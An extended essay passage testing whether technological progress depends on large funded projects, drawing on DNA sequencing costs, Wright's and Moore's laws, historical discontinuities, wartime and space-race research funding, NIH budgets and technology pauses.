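Medicine benefited more slowly than the fall in sequencing costs might suggest. In 2008 researchers reported the genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, which they had sequenced in two months for less than $1 million. They found 3.3 million single-base variants. To use such a list, doctors need to know which variants cause disease and what treatment would help. Finding out requires studies of many patients and then clinical trials, and NHGRI's cost per genome excludes both.

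When Illumina announced its new machines, the Center for Genetics and Society's *The $1,000 Genome* argued that a milestone expected to revolutionise medicine had so far mainly given the company good publicity. The centre is a campaigning group, but NHGRI staff also distinguish research costs from medical ones. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that standards are considerably higher for clinical use than for research, and that cancer specialists may need each base read more than 90 times.

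NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* cites a much more favourable estimate by the research firm Battelle, which credits federal investment in genomics with nearly $1 trillion of economic output by 2012, or $178 for every dollar spent. But economic output does not measure health, and some of this activity would probably have happened without the project.

Medical treatments lagged behind the initial excitement about the Human Genome Project. This delay is poor evidence for buy-in because much of it came from biological problems that the project had never set out to solve.

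### The funding that followed

A defender of the buy-in model can reply that government funding for sequencing continued after 2003. NHGRI budgeted about $1 billion for its sequencing centres between 2004 and 2011, more than twice the estimated cost of the draft and finished human sequences. The centres used the money to sequence other genomes and study disease. They also bought new machines early and reported faults to the manufacturers, so the government was an important early customer, as it had been for Boeing.

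NHGRI also paid directly for better technology. Its *$1,000 Genome Program* describes a series of grants that began in 2004, when a draft genome took 100 machines three to four months and cost about $10 million. The programme aimed to cut the cost to $100,000 in five years and to $1,000 in the next five. By NHGRI's figures, the cost met the first target on time, in 2009, and the second about five years late.

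Schloss says in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the grant programme helped to fund versions of virtually all the newer commercial sequencing methods. He ran the programme, so he is not a neutral judge, but the history of nanopore sequencing supports him. Two scientists had the idea in 1989 of reading DNA as it passed through a tiny hole in a membrane. They received an NHGRI grant in 1995 and published a demonstration a year later. Oxford Nanopore brought the first such machine to market in 2015, 26 years after the idea, and few private investors would have waited that long. The company received no direct funding from NHGRI, but it licensed technology from many researchers who had.

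The original project also made the new machines more useful. Researchers can place short reads by comparing them with the reference genome, which is much easier than assembling a genome from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio argue that the high cost of the first genome made the low cost of later ones possible. This is good evidence for weak buy-in.

The later grants explain less about the machines that caused the fastest fall in cost, because work on those machines had begun before the grants. NHGRI announced its first awards under the new programme in October 2004, and 454's machine went on sale the following year. *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020) says that researchers and companies were already working on alternatives to Sanger's method in 2003. Two Cambridge chemists had founded Solexa in 1998 with private backing,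 and Illumina bought the company in 2007 for about $600 million. The grants may still have helped such firms to improve their machines.

### A definition that nothing could refute

If all these later payments count as buy-in, no result could have contradicted the model. If costs had stopped falling in 2003, the model's defenders could have said that progress ends when a project ends. Costs fell faster instead, so they can say that other people must have been paying.

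Strong buy-in would be testable if its defenders set a minimum size for a large project before looking at the results. Suppose the minimum is $400 million a year, which the Human Genome Project only just meets. From 2004 to 2011, NHGRI budgeted between $110 million and $163 million a year for its sequencing centres, and far less for its technology awards. Private companies may have spent more in total, but they were competing rather than working on a single project. By this standard, sequencing improved fastest without a large project, so strong buy-in is false.

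Lowering the minimum to $100 million a year would save strong buy-in, since the centres' budget would then qualify. But the claim would be much less interesting, because many funders could afford that much without a war or a national commitment. Levin and Maas found five technology companies that each spent over $10 billion a year on research, more than a hundred times this minimum.

The model should also predict how progress changes when the budget does. The centres' funding fell by about 45% from its peak while sequencing costs fell faster than before. Private spending or delayed effects of earlier research could explain the mismatch, but a defender of the model would need to estimate their size. Without such estimates, crediting "later investment" doesn't explain why the technology kept improving.

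Counting private investment as buy-in also weakens the argument against runaway growth. Companies developed cheaper machines partly because the Human Genome Project had created laboratories that wanted to buy them. Schloss and colleagues say that funding agencies also saw growing opportunities to use sequencing in biology. In both cases, earlier success helped attract more funding. The argument assumes that this does not happen, so its defenders cannot use this funding to explain why progress did not stall and still keep that assumption.

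Even so, the fall in sequencing costs did not accelerate indefinitely. The yearly decline rose from 32% to 80%, then slowed to less than 20%, except in 2015. Success attracted money, but not enough to keep progress accelerating after the new machines had produced their largest savings.

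## Progress without a single large project

Under strong buy-in, a technology with no large project behind it should hardly improve. DNA sequencing is an imperfect test because it began with such a project. But researchers have collected cost records for dozens of ordinary products, from polyester to milk, and most of these products became cheaper without any national programme.

### Learning curves

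In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that aeroplanes become cheaper in a regular way as manufacturers build more of them. A regular fall of this kind is a learning curve. In its usual form, now known as Wright's law, the cost of one unit is

C = B x^(−w)

where x is the number of units anyone has ever made, and B and w are positive constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, for example, the cost falls by 20% with every doubling, whether from 100 units to 200 or from one million to two million. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things, so cumulative production is a rough measure of the effort they have put in.

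Moore's law originally concerned transistors, but researchers also use the name for a general rule that cost falls exponentially with time:

C = B e^(−mt)

Under Wright's law, a technology stops improving if people stop buying it and production ends. The general form of Moore's law has it improving regardless of spending, so anyone who thinks progress depends on buy-in has to reject that law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with the later data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was only slightly worse. A rule based on each year's production, which captures the advantage of large factories, did worse over short periods, which suggests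 that experience matters as well as scale.

Wright's law and Moore's law gave such similar results because production of almost every technology in the sample grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law makes cost fall exponentially at the rate wg, where w is the exponent in Wright's law. Moore's law also makes cost fall exponentially. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with other patterns of production growth to tell the two laws apart. Their data therefore cannot show what happens when buyers leave, which is the most important question for the buy-in model. The sample also excludes any product without ten unbroken years of data, so it omits technologies that people soon abandoned.

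If demand merely stops growing, Wright's law predicts that prices will keep falling, but more and more slowly. Around 2010, production of solar panels was doubling about every three years and their price had been falling by about 10% a year, which implies a fall of about 26% for each doubling of cumulative production. At that growth rate, all the panels ever made equal about 4.3 years of current production. If production then stayed flat, the next doubling of the total would take 4.3 years instead of three, the one after that 8.7, and the one after that 17.

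*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) covers 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, so it is not an independent check. Farmer and Lafond found a statistically significant fall in cost for 53 of them. The table shows some of their average rates, converted to yearly percentages.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
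| Hard disks | 20 | −44% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −36% |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −11% |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% |
| Wind turbines in Denmark | 20 | −4% |
| Milk in the United States | 79 | −2% |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% (not significant) |

The data do not record who paid for these improvements. But milk had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, and its cost still fell 2% a year, to roughly a fifth of its initial level over the period. One clear case of this kind is enough to refute strong buy-in, and the list contains dozens of plausible ones, many of them industrial chemicals.

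In the same data, a few years of fast progress followed by a few slow ones are weak evidence that a project sped up progress and that its end slowed it. Farmer and Lafond treat costs as following a trend with random yearly shocks that accumulate. For solar panels, the yearly change averages about −10%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the price will rise in about one year in four even though the trend never changes. Farmer and Lafond also found that good and bad years tend to come in runs.

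They then made more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate the random-shock model predicts. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. If progress depended mainly on a few political decisions to fund large projects, past trends should have predicted later costs much less accurately.

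### Solar panels and computer chips

Solar power and nuclear power came into use at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells powered a satellite, Vanguard I, in 1958. Governments spent far more on nuclear research, but the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars, while Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling solar panels for around $0.10 a watt, although a glut had pushed that price below many firms' costs.

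Solar panels became cheap with the help of public money. Several governments paid for research, and some subsidised buyers. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. But no single programme covered the whole period, and prices had been falling for decades before the German scheme began. Because the subsidies increased production, they are better evidence for Wright's law than for the view that solar power needed one large project.

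Computer chips have improved even more steadily. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, or 104 billion on each. The number on a single piece has therefore doubled every 2.1 years on average, partly because chips have become larger.

No single method of making chips lasted that long. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long trend as many overlapping S-curves, each from a different innovation. AI Impacts notes that progress in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth across major changes in the technology. This fits Kurzweil's account of successive methods. If each new method had waited for a separate large project, we would expect gaps between the curves.

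Chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research, so the smooth trend was partly a target that they paid to meet. According to Rock's law, the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, a new factory would cost about a thousand times as much after forty years. Many competing firms met these costs year after year, largely by selling earlier chips.

### How often progress jumps

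Under the weak buy-in model, technology can improve steadily without large projects, but most of the big advances come from them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technology, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It selected technologies in which a jump seemed likely, so its figures overstate how common jumps are in general.

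They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new device now reaches 800 units, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it reached 100 years, and robust if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

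They found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were also robust. Ten events caused those 14. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. Even if a big project had caused every one of them, most of the progress would have come in smaller steps. Big projects could still have contributed more than this by making later steps easier.

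*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events but does not classify them by funding. The last column below is a rough classification based on her account and general history. Where an event caused jumps in several measures, the table gives only one.

| Event | Size of jump in years | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | over 1,000 | Egyptian king |
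| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | about 400 | Private company |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Private company |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Private companies |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Competitors for a newspaper's prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 | Public authority |
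| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | Manhattan Project |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | Soviet missile programme |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | 140 | University laboratories |

The number of the ten that followed a large funded project depends on how such a project is defined. Nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile clearly came from national research programmes. If any expensive undertaking with a single goal counts, the total rises to eight, with only the flight and the superconductor left out. If the project must have cost at least $400 million a year, as the Human Genome Project barely did, probably only the bomb and the missile qualify, though the cost of a pyramid can't be estimated reliably. Weak buy-in therefore passes only under the loose definition.

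Even when a project came first, it did not always determine the size of the jump. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Similarly, aeroplanes had been improving gradually for years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners.

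The telegraph is better evidence for buy-in. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858. The technology was ready, or nearly so, but the cable's promoter, Cyrus Field, then struggled to raise money. Grace attributes most of the eight-year wait for a second working cable to this lack of support.

The pyramids look like an even clearer jump and stall. Within about a century of Djoser's pyramid, Egyptian builders raised the record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. But a record height depends on what rulers want as well as what builders can do. AI Impacts says that many records for buildings and ships came about because somebody had the means and the desire to build, not because methods or materials had changed much.

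Particle accelerators show that large projects can also produce smooth progress. Record-breaking machines are expensive and usually need public money, but the survey found no jump in the energy they reached equal to ten or more years of progress. A regular series of big projects can produce much the same pattern as continuous investment.

The survey also fits poorly with the prediction that progress stalls after a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which a material superconducts, for instance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, jumps more often start a period of faster progress than briefly interrupt slow progress.

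### Growth before research budgets

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but its earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. Most of this acceleration happened before governments and firms had large research budgets. Hanson described the acceleration in a 2000 paper as a sequence of three modes, based on hunting, farming and industry. In his account, growth is roughly steady within each mode and about a hundred times as fast as in the mode before.

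Industrialisation happened faster than earlier history would suggest. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted his model of accelerating growth to data from before 1820 and simulated later growth. Real output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, adding the earlier growth to the data each time, and output was again above the 90th percentile. The industrial revolution was therefore probably a real break in the trend, and no national research programme preceded it.

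Roodman gives an example of how ordinary reinvestment can speed up growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If reinvestment rises in proportion, the next generation adds 4 units to each input, which takes each from 2 to 6. Output is then 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

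People pay for every step in this example, but no step requires a special project. As in the growth equation, output can explode even when ideas become harder to find. This result depends most on the assumption that a share of output goes to technology. If technology instead improves at a fixed rate, regardless of output, as in the economist Robert Solow's model, growth settles to a steady pace.

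Growth in world output has slowed since the 1960s, from more than 5% a year in that decade to about 3% a year in the 2010s. Slower population growth accounts for roughly half of the difference. The world spent far more on research in the 2010s, so large research budgets were neither necessary for the earlier acceleration nor sufficient to continue it.

### The rising cost of steady progress

Progress without a large project may still need more and more money. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2018) compared the pace of improvement in several fields with the number of researchers. Scott Alexander summarises their results on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, but by 2018 maintaining that growth took eighteen times as many researchers as in 1971. On this measure, research productivity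 fell by about 6% a year, or by half every eleven years.

Other fields showed the same pattern. Research on crops grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1% a year and growth in maize yields apparently slowed. Across the American economy, the average researcher became about 25 times less productive over ninety years.

Many people at a conference on the paper asked Webb whether it was fair to compare a percentage improvement in chips with an absolute number of researchers. He replied that a typical discovery brings a percentage improvement. For example, a material that allows 5% more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip had a hundred before or a million. If so, a constant number of equally productive researchers should produce a constant growth rate, which is the case φ = 1 in the growth equation.

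The chip figures imply a somewhat lower value of φ. At 35% a year, the number of transistors doubles every 2.3 years, so it doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 15% more researchers than the last. If λ is 1, this makes φ about 0.8. For the whole economy, with growth of about 2% a year, research effort rose about 3.5-fold for each doubling of technology, which makes φ about −0.8. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that progress gets harder much faster in the whole economy than in chips.

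The calculation assumes that the extra researchers were useful. Some people at the conference thought that only a few brilliant scientists make progress and that the rest add almost nothing. If they were right, λ in the growth equation would be close to zero, and chips might have improved as quickly with the workforce of 1971. The rise in research effort would have been wasted, and it would not be evidence that progress depends on funding. This is hard to believe of chip makers, because a firm that could match its rivals with an eighteenth of the staff would have had a strong reason to do so.

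#### Alexander's null hypothesis

Alexander argues that constant growth from exponentially growing effort should be the default assumption. If growth rates rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930 would have raised economic growth from 2% to 50% a year. Similarly, psychology began with perhaps ten researchers who made ten great discoveries in a generation, but today's hundred thousand psychologists do not make a hundred thousand great discoveries.

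His preferred explanation is that researchers find the easy things first. A man examining his own urine discovered phosphorus in 1669. To make element 117, scientists shipped a rare isotope from Tennessee to Russia, bombarded it with another in an accelerator, and detected a few atoms that lasted for milliseconds.

These examples are good evidence that progress is not proportional to the number of researchers, but they do not establish constant growth, because many other relationships would also produce growth below 50%. Kremer's long-run record also counts against Alexander's suggestion that the same pattern might extend back to ancient Greece. In that record, larger populations went with faster growth for most of history, and constant growth has been the rule for only a century or two.

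#### Chollet's argument for linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet makes the stronger claim that science has progressed only linearly, even though the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century and each discovery gave later scientists better tools. He thinks physics did not advance fifty times as much between 1940 and 1990 as in the fifty years before. This is a judgement, since he offers no measure of progress in understanding. His claim may even be compatible with Moore's law, because an exponential rise in transistors is linear when measured in doublings.

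Chollet supports the claim by simulating 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline.

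His figures do not fit that description. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, so the third would achieve only about 120. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, within about 2% of what they would be if total impact rose with the square root of total effort, which corresponds to φ = −1 with λ = 1 in the growth equation. Exponentially growing effort would then produce exponential progress at half the rate until the discoveries began to run out, so the simulation supports diminishing returns but not linear progress.

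Chollet recognises that new fields supply new discoveries, but he thinks founding a field also becomes harder over time, so the supply grows only linearly. He reaches this conclusion by applying the same model again, with the same weakness.

He also applies the idea to an AI that improves itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but by less than the one before. For example, if every discovery is worth half as much as the last, the total can never exceed twice the value of the first. The AI's speed then approaches a fixed limit while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress fades to almost nothing. This result depends on the total value of all discoveries being finite, and he accepts that progress might be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. Chollet calculates that exponentially growing computing resources could keep progress linear.

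### Continuous investment and runaway growth

Continuous investment from many sources fits these records better than isolated projects. Costs fell steadily in industries where many firms and customers spent money every year, and research effort also rose in the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured. This is still a kind of buy-in, but without the claim that progress depends on a few large funding decisions.

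The change weakens the argument that strong buy-in rules out runaway growth, since that argument fails if strong buy-in is false. It strengthens another argument against a runaway, that progress slows under constant research effort when φ is below 1. If φ is 0.8 and the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling of transistors would take 15% longer than the last, and after ten doublings the next would take four times as long as the first.

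Continuous investment is also more likely than an isolated project to grow when a technology succeeds. A war or a space race starts for reasons that have little to do with the technology's past performance. A chip maker pays for research out of sales, and better chips usually bring more sales. Lower prices can also increase production, which under Wright's law lowers prices further. With the solar figures above, this feedback loop would run away if each 1% fall in price raised yearly sales by more than about 2.3%.

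For chips, the condition φ + λη > 1 requires research effort to rise by more than 15% each time the number of transistors doubles, far less than the 3.5-fold rise needed for the whole economy. If effort had risen by 20% per doubling, entirely because of better chips, each doubling would have taken about 4% less time than the one before, and the pace would have more than doubled after twenty doublings.

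Research effort rose by about 15% per doubling. If success alone caused that rise, the response was exactly at the threshold, and it would be a strange coincidence for it to stay there for fifty years. More likely, much of the growth in research came from outside, through more graduates, richer customers and demand from other industries. Steady outside growth produces steady progress in the growth equation without that coincidence. In that case, chip progress would slow if the outside growth ended, and would accelerate out of control only if better chips by themselves began to expand research effort by more than 15% per doubling.

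## What remains after the funding ends

Project histories and cost records show when money arrived and when a technology improved, but not how much of the improvement the money caused. Several economists have tried to estimate this by comparing places, industries or years that received more research money with others that received less. Their results also help test whether progress stalls once a project closes.

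### Why famous projects are weak evidence

Suppose 20 of 100 research fields are about to advance quickly whether or not anyone starts a large project. A funder with good advisers starts ten projects, eight of them in those 20 fields. Eight of the ten funded fields then advance quickly, compared with 12 of the other 90. Large projects seem to make fast progress six times as likely, although in this example the money has no effect. If people later forget the two failures, every project they remember will have been a success.

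Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, warn that the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) may have chosen technologies that were "ripe for exploiting". They also mention its lesser-known programme to make synthetic penicillin, which failed despite early enthusiasm. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, describe NASA as "harvesting" technology because, in its hurry to reach the Moon, it looked for firms that already had something useful to sell.

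Nobody can observe the 1960s without Apollo, so the effect of a single project is very hard to measure. Studies that compare parts of an economy with more and less funding avoid this problem, but they miss any benefit that reaches every part equally. Clancy adds in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the results of one government programme may not be typical of research funding in general.

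### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a technology normally improves by 5% a year and that a five-year project raises this to 15%. When the project ends, the technology is 58% better than it would otherwise have been, which is about nine years of ordinary progress.

After the funding ends, the technology might return to its old trend. If improvement stopped, the old trend would catch up after about nine years, and the project would have made no difference in the long run. Or improvement might go back to 5% a year, leaving the technology permanently 58% ahead of the old trend. The project might also permanently raise the rate of improvement. At 6% a year, the lead would grow from 58% to about 90% after twenty years.

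Strong buy-in is true only if a large project raises the level of technology and almost no progress follows until the next large project, so a return to the old pace would refute it. Weak buy-in is true only if the level stays permanently higher, because a project that only brings an advance forward by a few years is not the main reason the advance happened.

Weak buy-in also allows a project to raise the growth rate permanently, but the argument against runaway growth would then fail. If every project permanently added one percentage point, a regular series of equally expensive projects would make growth faster and faster.

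In the growth equation, the outcome depends on φ. Suppose a project does ten years' worth of ordinary research almost at once, and the research budget is otherwise flat. The technology then stays ten years ahead of where it would have been, but the value of those ten years changes. The table again starts from growth of 5% a year.

| φ | Lead when the project ends | Lead 20 years later | Outcome |
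|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | Returns towards the old trend |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | Permanently higher level |
| 1.5 | 78% | 300% | Faster and faster growth |

A lead that keeps growing may mean that φ + λη is above 1, the threshold for runaway growth. But a project can also change the research input directly, for example by persuading firms to open laboratories. The lead would then grow for a while even if φ + λη is below the threshold, so a growing lead is good evidence of runaway growth only if it keeps growing for a long time.

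### American research contracts in the Second World War

OSRD is a nearly ideal test of what remains after funding ends, because its funding was large and sudden and ended soon after the war. Before the war, the federal government had paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

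Gross and Sampat grouped American patents into clusters by county and technology, so electronics and chemistry patents from the same county count separately. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from the 1940s that came from OSRD research, then compared the clusters' patenting from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, patenting grew at about the same pace in clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money as in those that received less. This makes it less likely that OSRD chose clusters where patenting was already growing faster.

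Patenting in the heavily funded clusters surged during the war, dipped when it ended, and then grew rapidly. Where the OSRD share was twice as high, patenting was 20% higher by 1960 and 30% higher by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where OSRD concentrated its radar research, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to about their prewar level. By 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

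Anyone measuring the effect in the late 1940s would have seen the stall that the buy-in model predicts. The most likely explanation for the later growth is that wartime research brought together people and firms who then attracted others. Companies moved research into these clusters, new firms started there, and patenting became less concentrated in the largest company. The growth did not depend on further government research, since the effect was similar whether clusters had a lot or a little of it after the war. It also did not come mainly from OSRD's contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions.

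More research money also followed. By the late 1960s, clusters with twice the OSRD share had about 20% more patents from government-funded research and about 20% more from other research. The first investment seems to have made later ones more likely, which weakens the case against a runaway effect.

The lead was still growing 25 years after the war, so this looks most like a permanently faster rate, of the three outcomes. But some of the difference came from research moving out of less heavily funded clusters, where patenting declined. The whole effect was in the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and most of it was in electronics. The data end in 1970, and the lead may have levelled off later, once firms had finished moving.

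The national effect is harder to isolate. After the war, patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily rose over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France, relative to technologies it had not funded. This suggests that the gains did not come only from research moving between American counties. However, patent counts do not measure how much better products became, so they cannot show that technology as a whole improved faster.

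### Local effects of the space race

The evidence from the space race is much less favourable. To avoid relying on NASA's own choice of contractors, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports to identify the technologies that the Soviet space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for similar work. This showed which industries in which counties were already well placed, before NASA existed, to win space contracts.

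They followed these industries through manufacturing surveys from 1947 to 1992. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says the industries that benefited grew by 35% to 50% relative to others. Neighbouring counties and other industries in the same county had no measurable gains. Firms hired more people and bought more equipment but did not become noticeably more productive. The effects were not much larger by the early 1990s.

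The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) describes the programme's economic effects as "only modest" in its abstract. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general (Florida State University, 2026). The 2023 draft put the gain in local output at $1.60 per dollar. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely on the exact number, but neither version finds a clear gain in productivity.

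Productivity in the space industries therefore stayed on its old trend. Kantor thinks this is because Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. If he is right, even a spectacular jump in what people can do may do little to advance other technologies.

Kantor and Whalley's results are a poor test of what happens when funding stops, however, because NASA kept spending more in these places after the Moon landings. The estimates also leave out research at universities and NASA's own centres, which may have produced more new knowledge than the contractors did. Productivity here means revenue for a given amount of labour and capital, so it can miss quality improvements that firms don't charge for.

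### Government research and national productivity

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) looked for effects on the whole country. They reviewed the research budgets Congress had approved since the Second World War for five agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tried to isolate changes that were largely unexpected and unrelated to other influences on productivity. They then tracked business productivity, meaning output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, for up to 15 years after each change.

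In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that an increase in non-military research funding that adds 1% to the government's stock of research capital eventually raises productivity by about 0.2%. The effect is clearest after 8 to 15 years. They estimate that non-military research has returned between 140% and 210% a year. They find little sign of a lasting gain from military research, though its benefits may take more than 15 years to appear.

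Most of the extra non-military money went to NASA, which is surprising given Kantor and Whalley's results. Both findings can be true if the benefits of space research spread across the country or came from the universities and NASA centres that the local study leaves out. Some of the gain was also indirect, because state and local governments built more schools, roads and other infrastructure after research funding rose.

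The result fits a higher level of productivity better than faster growth, but 15 years of data is too little to show whether the higher level is permanent. Funding for universities and government laboratories also tended to stay high after an increase, so the study mainly measures the benefit of continued spending.

Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute about a fifth of business productivity growth since the Second World War to non-military government research. Their estimate covers everything from small university grants to Apollo, so it gives little support to the claim that large projects cause most big advances. It does not refute the claim either, because it leaves out private projects and military ones such as the atomic bomb.

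Their account of the slowdown after the 1960s is more favourable to buy-in. Productivity growth fell by about one percentage point. Slower growth in public research and infrastructure explains 0.36 to 0.43 points of that fall, and research accounts for at least half of this contribution. Slower growth in public research therefore probably did hold back progress, but more than half of the slowdown had causes other than research and infrastructure.

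### When the health research budget stopped growing

Congress roughly doubled the budget of NIH, the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The budget then stayed nearly flat for years, while inflation reduced what it could buy. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused serious problems for researchers. Universities had expanded, and many of the people they trained were looking for grants when the extra money ran out.

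A flat budget can reduce new research sharply because most of the money is already committed to earlier grants. Suppose every grant lasts four years and the budget has been growing by 15% a year, which doubles it in about five years. If growth stops, the only money for new grants comes from those that are ending, so the number of new grants falls by a third in the first year.

The actual fall in new NIH grants was smaller, but applications kept rising, and the share that succeeded dropped from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Young scientists were especially vulnerable because they did not yet have established laboratories. Freeman and Van Reenen argued that funding agencies should favour younger researchers, whose skills will remain useful for longer.

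These adjustment costs make a surge less productive than steady spending of the same total. New scientists take years to train, so λ is probably low when a budget rises quickly. If they leave research when the budget stops rising, some of their training is wasted.

Freeman and Van Reenen studied careers rather than medical progress, so their evidence does not fit any of the three outcomes. The cost of sequencing DNA fell fastest while the NIH budget was nearly flat.

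### Temporary and permanent cuts

Funding cuts test the buy-in model more directly than a flat budget does. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina et al., 2023) studied university researchers in narrow fields that temporarily lost a large part of their federal funding. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens's survey of the evidence, these researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies.

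They also obtained more patents, apparently because they turned to private sponsors, who have more reason to claim ownership of results. The additional patents tended to be less important, so patent counts can rise while research gets worse. This is another reason for caution about the wartime results.

In 2025 the American government cancelled many research grants and proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40%. It is too early to measure the effect on technology, but *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues, 2025) examines what a similar cut would have done in the past. The study used reviewers' scores to identify the grants that a smaller NIH would probably have rejected. More than half of the recent drugs in the study had patents that cited research from such grants.

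This shows how widely drug companies use the results of publicly funded research, but not how many drugs would have been lost without that funding. A company may cite a paper it did not need, and another funder might have paid for some of the rejected work.

### Technologies that paused and resumed

An interruption in funding sets a technology back temporarily if progress later catches up with its old trend, but permanently if progress only resumes at its old pace. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for cases of catch-up to judge whether AI would leap forward after a temporary ban. "Overhang" is the potential for rapid progress that builds up during a pause because other technologies keep improving.

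A review of several hundred graphs of technological progress found no ideal case, which would show a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 as industry turned to war production. Progress did not resume properly until 1963, when a car with a jet engine broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, thanks to engines others had developed for aircraft, but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

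Optical cables returned to their old trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause. The next generation of cables needed three major changes to work together, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. The cables therefore show that a technology can catch up after a delay, but they are not evidence that it will catch up after losing funding.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom remove restrictions completely. Scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, for example, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Investors lose interest during a pause, and skilled people find other careers, as some biomedical researchers did after 2003. Suppliers may also improve their products more slowly after losing an important customer.

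The lack of catch-up supports weak buy-in because it suggests that years of lost research can leave a technology permanently behind. It also casts doubt on the quick recovery that Naik's commenter expected after a temporary cut. That recovery depends on research budgets growing quickly afterwards, which may not happen in a field that has lost its investors and specialists.

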